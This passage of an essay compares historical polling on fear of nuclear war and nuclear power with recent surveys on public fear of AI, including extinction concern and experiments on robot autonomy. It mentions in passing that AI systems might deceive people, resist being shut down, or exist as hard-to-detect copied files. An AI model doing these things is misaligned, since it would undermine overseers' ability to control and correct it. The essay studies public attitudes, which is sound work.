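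An evolutionary psychologist could reply that culture doesn't explain why people keep telling this story. Wilson and colleagues offer a partial answer. They write that emotionally arousing information spreads more easily, and that this tendency may have evolved because it helped people pass on news of danger. If so, a film about a robot that takes over would succeed partly because people inherited an interest in warnings. They needn't also have inherited a fear of powerful agents, since the same interest would spread stories about plagues, sharks and poisoned sweets.

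Inheritance and culture could also work together, as they do in the monkeys that learned to fear snakes from a video. A similar experiment could test the fear of power. Children who know little about robots could watch an actor look nervous around a robot that overpowers others, or around one that is equally strange but weak. If evolution prepared people to fear power, the children should learn to fear the strong robot more easily. If they learned both fears equally well, as the toddlers in Dubi's study did with rubber snakes and flowers, the fear of power would probably depend more on the adults around them than on inheritance.

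## What happened to the fear of nuclear weapons

In March 1951, nine months into the Korean War, 76% of Americans told Gallup they expected another world war within five years. Most assumed it would be nuclear, according to polls cited in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986). Schools held air-raid drills, and in a 1960 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans favoured a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. Hardly anyone asks for bomb shelters now. The sleepless woman's friend could call this a precedent, in which a new technology terrified people, the disaster never came, and they got over it.

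### Expectations of war since 1950

Gallup asked its five-year question 21 times between 1950 and 1965. It usually asked whether the country was "likely to get into another world war". *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprints the results, and the table shows the main turning points.

| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | China had entered the Korean War |
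| December 1954 | 50% | An armistice had ended the fighting in Korea |
| August 1959 | 19% | The Soviet leader was about to visit the United States |
| July 1960 | 47% | The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane |
| March 1961 | 32% | A new president had taken office |
| September 1961 | 53% | East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall |
| April 1963 | 24% | The Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully |
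| June 1965 | 34% | The United States was sending more troops to Vietnam |

About the same share of Americans expected war in September 1961 as in December 1952, when 54% did, so they had not simply been getting used to the bomb.

The political scientist John Mueller found that during the Cold War, more people expected war after threats and troop movements, and fewer did after friendly gestures. For *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979), he compared the results of about 200 poll questions asked since 1944 with scores for how belligerent or conciliatory each side had been. Other researchers had worked out these scores from the front page of the New York Times.

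Mueller also warns against taking any single percentage literally. In late 1959, Gallup gave people a list of things that might happen in the next 20 years. Fewer of them chose atomic war between Russia and America than said they expected a world war within five years when asked the usual question. Changes in the answers to one question are therefore more informative than the percentage at any one time.

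After 1963, pollsters almost stopped asking whether people expected war, but in the spring of 1976, 43% of Americans still expected a world war within ten years. Later polls used different questions, so the figures in the next table are comparable only within a row.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the United States likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years? | 48% in April 1982, 28% around 1990, 37% in June 1998 |
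| Is the chance of a world war within ten years 50% or higher? | 52% at the end of 1983, 29% in 1989 |
| Are you concerned about a nuclear war in the next five years? | 61% in 2021, 69% in November 2022 |

The first row comes from Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*, the second from *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, and the third from a yearly survey by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the 2022 figure was the highest since the survey began in 2018, and linked the rise to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

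Expectations of a world war have risen again since then. *Western countries see World War III coming* (Ross, 2026) reports that people in the United States, Canada, Britain and France thought a third world war was more likely than not within five years, and that the share who predicted one had grown sharply in less than a year. So the polls show several rises and falls over 75 years, not a steady decline.

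Americans' opinion of the atomic bomb has mostly grown more negative, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of it faded over time. In 1945, just after Japan surrendered, 17% said that developing the bomb was a bad thing, compared with 61% in 1998.

### Expecting a war and worrying about one

The friend could find better support in polls about national problems. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. In a 1969 poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. By 2016, campaigners were looking for ways to revive public interest in nuclear war, and *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (FrameWorks Institute, 2016) offered them advice.

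But between 1959 and 1965, Americans didn't come to see war as less likely. In three Gallup polls in 1959, between 19% and 31% of people expected a world war within five years. In June 1965, 34% did. War had dropped down the list of problems even though slightly more people expected one. It may have dropped because other problems overtook it, and in the 1969 poll 63% of people mentioned Vietnam.

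Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the typical American adult seldom worried about nuclear war, even in the tense early 1980s. Yet people in a Pittsburgh survey on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske compares Americans to a friend who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and goes on with her normal life, which some people call brave and others see as denial.

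The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 should have produced more worry than anything else in the period. One American later recalled that on the night of President Kennedy's televised address, his parents moved his bed into their room because it might be the family's last night alive. But there is no national poll on expectations of war from that week. The best evidence is a study in which researchers reinterviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities whom they had interviewed that spring. The share who had thought about the bomb or fallout in the past week rose from just over a quarter to 65%. But their average score for negative feelings barely changed, and the share who said they were very happy rose from 23% to 28%. Only about 4% had done anything to protect themselves.

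Smith concludes that the public did not panic. That may be right, but the interviews ran from 27 October to 4 November and the two governments reached their agreement on 28 October, so many participants were probably describing their relief.

People who expected a nuclear war may also have behaved differently in ways that surveys of worry would miss. *Diminished Expectations* analysed telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save money. This is only a correlation, and gloomy people may save less for other reasons.

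### Why the bomb dropped out of public life

Boyer dates the change to September 1963, when the Senate ratified a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came the next spring, and the group disbanded. SANE, the most important group that had campaigned against testing, later dropped "Nuclear" from its full name. Magazine articles, novels and films about nuclear war became much rarer. Meanwhile, the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and later built missiles that could each carry up to 16 warheads.

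Habituation is the explanation that best fits the friend's view. In 1946 the American statesman Bernard Baruch predicted that familiarity would make the danger "seem less and less threatening". After 1963 the tests were out of sight and civil defence was winding down, so people had few reminders. But the public lost interest within months, which is fast for habituation, and became interested again in the early 1980s. The fear also remained easy to trigger. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast in November 1965, many people immediately thought a nuclear war had begun.

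A defender of habituation could reply that Bouton's rats also became afraid again when the setting changed, and that each crisis was a new setting. That is plausible, but it would mean that people stay calm only until something reminds them of the danger, so it gives no reason to expect the fear to fade for good.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton came to believe that Americans were deadening their feelings about the nuclear war they expected. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and thought they had carried on by doing the same, which he called psychic numbing. Brandon Stoddard, the television executive behind *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, says in a documentary that people had taken the fear and "shoved it back on a shelf in the back of their minds" (quoted in Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis).

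Numbing would explain how Fiske's respondents could expect to die in a nuclear war yet seldom worry about it. Boyer objects that it can't explain the timing, because people could have numbed themselves just as well in 1958 or 1982, when many were protesting. The idea is also hard to test, since Lifton can count calm as a sign of buried fear.

Fiske gives a more ordinary reason for people's inaction, that most of them do little about any political issue beyond voting and didn't expect to make a difference to this one. After *The Day After* was broadcast, the presenter Ted Koppel asked the secretary of state, George Shultz, what ordinary citizens could do, and Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. Powell also cites a study of high-school seniors in which those who felt more despair about humanity's future were less interested in government. Some of the people who stayed quiet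 may still have been afraid but had given up.

Others trusted deterrence, the idea that neither side would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made this official doctrine in the 1960s, and in 1968 Business Week wrote that life with the bomb had turned out "less frightening than it once seemed". In 1982 the United States still relied on deterrence, but nearly half of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within ten years. If trust in deterrence had kept people calm, that trust had since weakened.

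Part of the fear ended because the danger was reduced. In the late 1950s, many people were afraid of fallout from nuclear tests, and in 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in wheat and milk. Protesters marched, and by the end of that year 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary pause in testing. The 1963 treaty then stopped the American, Soviet and British tests that had spread most of the fallout. Public fear helped bring this about, as it had with the railway brakes after Armagh.

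The treaty did much less to reduce the danger of war. Boyer calls the arms agreements of the period largely cosmetic, though he grants that people had some reason to feel safer, because relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had improved even as their arsenals grew. People also had some reason to feel safer in the late 1980s, when the Cold War was ending and expectations of war fell by almost half.

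No single explanation fits all the polls. International tension accounts well for how likely people thought a nuclear war was, and Vietnam explains much of why nuclear war fell down the list of problems. Low worry among people who expected to die in such a war is the best evidence for numbing, but a sense of powerlessness would explain it about as well. Habituation may have contributed at every stage, but each rise and fall can be explained without it.

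### What survival proves

The friend's other argument is that the disaster never came, so the fear must have been exaggerated. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945. The chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one would be

$$0.99^{81} \approx 44\%$$

Survival would not be very surprising. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of survival would be 92%. So someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely, which is weak evidence for the friend's view.

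Survival is stronger evidence against very high estimates. At a risk of 5% a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is under 2%. A 50% chance of war within five years implies a risk of about 13% a year, and if the risk had stayed that high, the chance of surviving until now would be about 1 in 75,000. People who said in 1951 that they expected war would therefore have been badly wrong if they had meant that the danger would last for generations. But Gallup asked them only about the next five years, and even if the chance of war was 50%, they had an even chance of seeing no war in that time.

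The Pittsburgh estimate fits what happened better. If the average respondent had about 40 years left, a one-third chance of nuclear war in that time comes to roughly 1% a year. At that rate, the world had about a 65% chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1983 to 2026, which it did avoid.

Counting the years without war leaves out the times when one nearly started. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Stanislav Petrov faced a real version of the problem of Nesse's radar operator, who has to tell missiles from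 geese. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way, and Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

These incidents make it harder to believe that the risk of nuclear war was tiny, but they don't show how large it was. An optimist could say that a person or a safeguard stopped the error each time, as intended. If five such incidents each had a 10% chance of leading to war (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of avoiding war in all five was 59%, compared with 95% if each had a 1% chance.

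Ordinary people couldn't react to most of this, because the Soviet incidents stayed secret for years. The polls followed the tension people could see in the news, which could differ from the actual danger. Even when the public knew about a close call, it didn't stay frightened. In April 1963, six months after McNamara had thought he "might never see another Saturday night", only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. The crisis may have made both governments more careful, or people may have taken a narrow escape as proof that they were safe, but the polls don't show which explanation is right.

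### Bombs and the states that held them

A bomb has no goals, so fear of it isn't obviously fear of a more powerful agent. The agents were the governments that could use it, and people distinguished between them. In Moore's 1998 poll, 89% of Americans said that nuclear weapons would pose a serious threat to world peace in the hands of Iraq, which had none, while 13% said so of Britain, which already had them.

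Americans' views of the communist powers changed in the same way. In 1961, 49% of Americans expected Russia to be the greater threat to world peace by 1970, and 32% chose China. By the end of 1964, 20% chose Russia and 59% chose China. China had tested its first bomb that October, but its arsenal was far smaller than the Soviet Union's. As in the laboratory studies of angry faces and outsiders, people seem to have cared more about hostility than about strength.

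The history of nuclear fear is relevant to fear of powerful agents, but the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly matched for most of the Cold War. Deterrence works only if each side can hurt the other badly and both want to survive. People who were calm about the Soviet Union because it feared American missiles would not have that reason to be calm about a superintelligence, which humans might have no way to threaten. The two governments could also count each other's missile silos from space, but a dangerous AI could be a copied file, which would be much harder to detect.

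Another difference is that people mostly stopped seeing the bomb after 1963, whereas hundreds of millions use AI every week. Regular use might reduce fear of AI much more than not seeing the bomb reduced fear of it. But it would also give people more chances to see AI go wrong, and the nuclear record can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Reactors

Like AI, nuclear power promised ordinary people large benefits, so it is a closer comparison in that respect. In the 1960s Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, described future plants in park-like settings, "as close to an extension of nature as any human enterprise". Boyer thinks such images made nuclear weapons less terrifying.

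The effect didn't last. Robin Hanson has written that about fifty years ago the public saw a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and "basically voted no". In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted in a referendum to stop a finished plant from opening. In the United States the vote was mostly a metaphor, and rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand were much of the reason nuclear power stalled. Hanson's lesson is nearly the opposite of the friend's. He thinks people usually accept new technology because they don't foresee what it will change, and he worries that seeing AI's effects clearly will frighten them into stopping it.

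The psychologist Paul Slovic helped to explain why reactors frightened people so much. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated hazards on many qualities. Slovic used the term dread risk for a group of qualities that tended to go together, including how uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly a hazard seemed and how unfairly it spread its risks and benefits. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power both scored near the top. When members of the League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it 20th.

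Nuclear power is probably the best case for the view that people can fear a technology too much. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, but it has never caused the same dread. A reactor isn't an agent, so an inherited fear of powerful agents doesn't explain the excessive fear. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Nuclear Fear* (1988), traces it to culture. He finds stories about death rays and mad scientists with atomic powers decades before Hiroshima, and argues that people later transferred some of their anxiety about weapons to reactors. If he is right, one reason people seemed less afraid of the bomb in the 1970s is that they were protesting against power stations instead.

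Opposition to nuclear power now seems to be weakening in the United States, nearly half a century after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Brenan (2026) reports growing support for nuclear power in *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*. But people could be changing their minds because they want cheaper or cleaner electricity, and still not want to live next to a reactor.

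## Whether fear of AI falls as AI becomes stronger and more familiar

If using a technology makes people less afraid of it, fear of AI should be falling by now. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

Surveys of Americans show the same growth in AI use through late 2025. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Growth may have stalled since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI was 16% in February and March 2026 and 21% in June and July.

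### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked people since before ChatGPT's release whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and pollsters have repeated few other questions about AI over that period. The table gives the share of each age group who said they were more concerned, as reported in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
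|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous. Use of AI has grown greatly since then, but the national figure has hardly moved. The share who are more excited than concerned has fallen from 18% in 2021 to 9%.

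National concern about AI has held steady, but the trend differs by age. Concern has fallen by 12 points since 2023 among people aged 50 to 64, as the friend would expect, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30. Adults under 30 are also much more likely to use AI than the oldest group. In Annenberg's summer survey, 15% of them never used it, compared with 34% of people aged 65 and over.

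In May 2026, pollsters at CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that this might be because they were more familiar with AI. That explanation doesn't fit well with Pew's survey the next month, in which 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024 and about the same as among people aged 30 to 64.

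Other surveys, by Gallup and Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026. That year, nearly four in ten said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, Semafor reported.

Concern about extinction also fell and then rose again. In April 2023, a few weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov found 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% by the end of 2024. The share then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

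The question may also have made people seem more worried than they were, since its wording makes it easy to assume that AI could end humanity. In 2023, YouGov tried another version that first asked how likely AI was to do so, listing it with eight other possible causes. It did not ask people who thought this impossible how concerned they were.

YouGov's panel is also open to anyone who signs up. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such polls and compares five recent surveys that recruited people at random. More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a separate poll from late September 2026, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

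This pattern looks more like that of nuclear fear, which rose sharply after alarming news and partly fell in between, than like a steady decline.

### How much of it is fear of AI itself

Most of these questions don't ask about AI as an agent that could overpower people. When a survey lists particular worries, far fewer people tend to report that one than more ordinary ones. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 63% of Americans were very concerned about fake video and audio, while 16% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

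Researchers have also mixed these worries together. Liang and Lee, who linked science fiction to fear of AI, measured that fear with four items, including one about robots "that can make their own decisions and take their own actions" and another about robots that replace people at work. Kieslich and colleagues criticise the scale for combining the two. A warehouse worker who fears losing their job could score fairly high without ever having worried about a machine that disobeys.

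Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating fear of AI itself from fear of the people who use it. In September 2026, its interviewers asked Americans how concerned they were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned. Respondents could still have had in mind terrorists who use AI to design a virus. But the interviewers also asked which worried them more, humans who use AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents that do so themselves, and 52% said humans and 33% said autonomous agents.

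Since 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 33% picked AI agents as the greater worry, at least 40% were concerned about survival but did not pick AI agents. Some of them may still fear AI agents, since people had to choose. Even so, the poll does not show that 73% fear an AI takeover. Many people seem to fear other people with a powerful tool, and 74% of the same sample had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

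About eight in ten adults want the government to keep AI under human control, but nearly as many want the government to protect workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The demand for control is more like the way Boehm's foragers restrained an overbearing hunter than like terror.

Few polls ask about fear itself. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. Of these respondents, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 23% "scared" and 23% "hopeful". So roughly half of those who might count as worried in a typical poll didn't describe themselves as scared.

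Some people who think AI will probably kill everyone don't treat it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% said human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title is a bit unfair, since voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two.

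Another problem with testing fear of more powerful agents is that many people don't think AI is more powerful than they are, or soon will be. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 26% thought AI was better than professionals at scientific research, and 28% thought it would be in ten years. For running a business, the figures were 12% and 14%. AI has become much stronger since 2022, but an inherited fear can respond only to strength that people notice. Many people may not have experienced AI as the kind of more powerful agent that the evolutionary account is about.

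### Why the national trend can't settle it

The view that fear will fade makes a prediction about familiarity, but AI has become stronger while people were getting used to it. A simple model shows the difficulty:

$$\Delta F = -a\,\Delta U + b\,\Delta C + \Delta N$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in average fear, $\Delta U$ the change in use and $\Delta C$ the change in how capable people think AI is. $\Delta N$ covers everything else that affects fear, such as news and politics. $a$ is how much fear falls as use grows, and $b$ is how much it rises with perceived capability.

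Pew's national figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023. Familiarity might have lowered it by, say, ten points while greater capability raised it by ten, or neither might have had any effect. More years of the same survey won't do much to distinguish these explanations if use and capability keep rising together.

News and politics matter too. YouGov (2023) reported that, after six years of tracking, the share of people in Britain who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points in 2023. ChatGPT grew rapidly that year, but leading researchers also signed a public statement that compared the risk from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war.

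Changes in concern among US liberals and conservatives give a better clue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups lived through the same improvements in AI, and they probably use it about equally often. In Annenberg's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans never used AI, while 16% and 17%, respectively, used it almost every day.

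Neither familiarity nor capability explains why only one political side became more worried. A more likely reason is that AI became a partisan issue, with President Trump opposed to slowing it down. The split also counts against the claim that the recent rise in worry comes from an inherited fear of powerful agents, because conservatives presumably inherited that fear too.

### Users, experts and everyone else

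People who use AI often feel more positive about it. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 32% of Americans used AI at least weekly. Of these, 51% expected its effect on society to be positive and 27% expected it to be negative. Among all Americans, the figures were 26% and 47%, which implies about 14% and 56% among those who used AI less often or never.

This is the best survey evidence for the friend's view, but people choose whether to use AI. Nearly half of the British public would rather avoid it, according to King's College London (2026). If worried people avoid AI and hopeful people use it, users will be more positive than non-users even if using AI changes nobody's mind. The same problem applied to the evidence on people who handle snakes.

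The national polls can't test whether using AI makes people less negative about it, because use changes too slowly between surveys. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 37% of Americans used AI at least weekly, five points more than the previous June. If weekly use made people 29 points less likely to expect a negative effect, the whole gap between 56% and 27%, five points more users would lower the national figure by about 1.5 points. The figure fell by one point, from 47% to 46%, but the 2025 survey had a margin of error of about four points, so that fall is not evidence either way.

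Unlike use of AI, knowledge of it is associated with more fear. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. People with high scores were more likely to see the risks of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons not to develop it. But the test covered AI's ability to deceive people and resist being shut down, so having read about the dangers would have helped people score well.

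Working in technology seems to make little difference. In another survey by YouGov, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

AI researchers know the systems best, and they are more enthusiastic than the public but far from sure that AI is safe. In 2024 Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts and found 47% more excited than concerned and 15% more concerned than excited, almost the reverse of the public's answers. But when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave it at least a 10% chance.

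Familiarity may have calmed some of these researchers without changing what they think could happen, but their choice of career would explain their calm equally well. People who find AI exciting train to build it, some who are worried join safety teams, and a few, like Jacob Coxon, become worried enough to leave.

### Countries that use AI most

A Gallup survey of 37 countries suggests that familiarity with AI does not reduce worry about it. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do in the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Still, in 34 of the 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

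Ipsos found a similar split in a 2026 survey of 32 countries, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% called it positive.

Within the United States, regular users of AI are more positive about it than non-users. That can be true in every country even if the countries with the most users are the most worried, so the differences between countries don't show that using AI frightens people. Rich countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. An accountant in Toronto may have more to lose from automation than a shopkeeper in Jakarta who sees AI as a chance to get ahead. The countries also have different films, newspapers and governments, so the results fit the view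 that people learn the fear from their culture, but they fit other explanations too.

These differences count against a strong version of the inherited-fear hypothesis. If everyone inherits much the same wariness and the same few AI models are available almost everywhere, something else has to explain why Americans are so much more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries.

### Following people and changing one thing at a time

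Unlike a single comparison of users with non-users, a panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show whether people became less worried about AI before or after they started using it. If a woman stops worrying in March and starts using a chatbot in June, a single interview in July can't distinguish her from a woman who stopped worrying because she used a chatbot. Interviews in February, April and July would show that her worry fell first. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so some of the same people have probably answered its question in more than one year. But its published figures are for age groups, whose members change as people get older. Someone who was 28 in the 2023 survey is no longer in the youngest group.

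Even a panel can't rule out that something else, such as a new job, changed both a person's habits and her mood, but random assignment can. A company that buys an AI agent could give it to a randomly chosen half of its staff six months before the rest. Both halves would read the same news and know about the same new models, so a clear difference in fear after six months would come from using the agent. If the company also gave some people a weak agent and others a strong one, it could estimate $a$ and $b$ separately.

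Psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to a machine's power, mostly using robots. In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people videos of robots. Some participants learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while others saw robots without that freedom. Those who saw the autonomous robots thought robots in general were a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, and to what makes humans distinctive. They were also more opposed to robotics research.

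A robot's abilities also seem to affect how threatening people find it, though perhaps only in combination with other features. In a 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, participants watched either a very humanlike robot or a plainly mechanical one. Among participants told that robots could outperform people at various mental and physical tasks, the humanlike robot seemed more threatening than the mechanical one. Among those not told this, the two seemed about equally threatening.

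These experiments and the German survey, in which people found AI most threatening when it made decisions, suggest that $b$ is above zero. If AI became more autonomous and familiarity stayed the same, people would probably feel more threatened. However, the experiments are old and measured reactions to a short video of a robot, not to an agent that participants had worked with for a year. They also measured threats to jobs and safety together, so they don't isolate fear of an agent that could overpower people.

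News can make people more worried about AI even when neither AI nor their experience of it has changed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about a possible AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

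*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, because they were more likely to see it as magical and feel awe when it did something that seemed to need a human mind. The link was strongest for such tasks. Across 27 countries, those with lower average AI literacy were also more receptive to AI. These results contradict the common assumption that the public will accept AI once it understands AI better.

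The less knowledgeable participants were more willing to use AI even though they tended to think it less capable and less ethical, and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Their greater fear seems to conflict with the American polls in which people who knew more about AI were more worried about extinction. Both results could be right, because the surveys measured knowledge differently and covered different harms.

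Willingness to use AI is a poor measure of how afraid people are, so the growth of ChatGPT can't show that fear is fading. In the King's College survey, 41% of people in Britain said they were afraid of AI, yet 43% expected to use it in the future and only 26% did not expect to.
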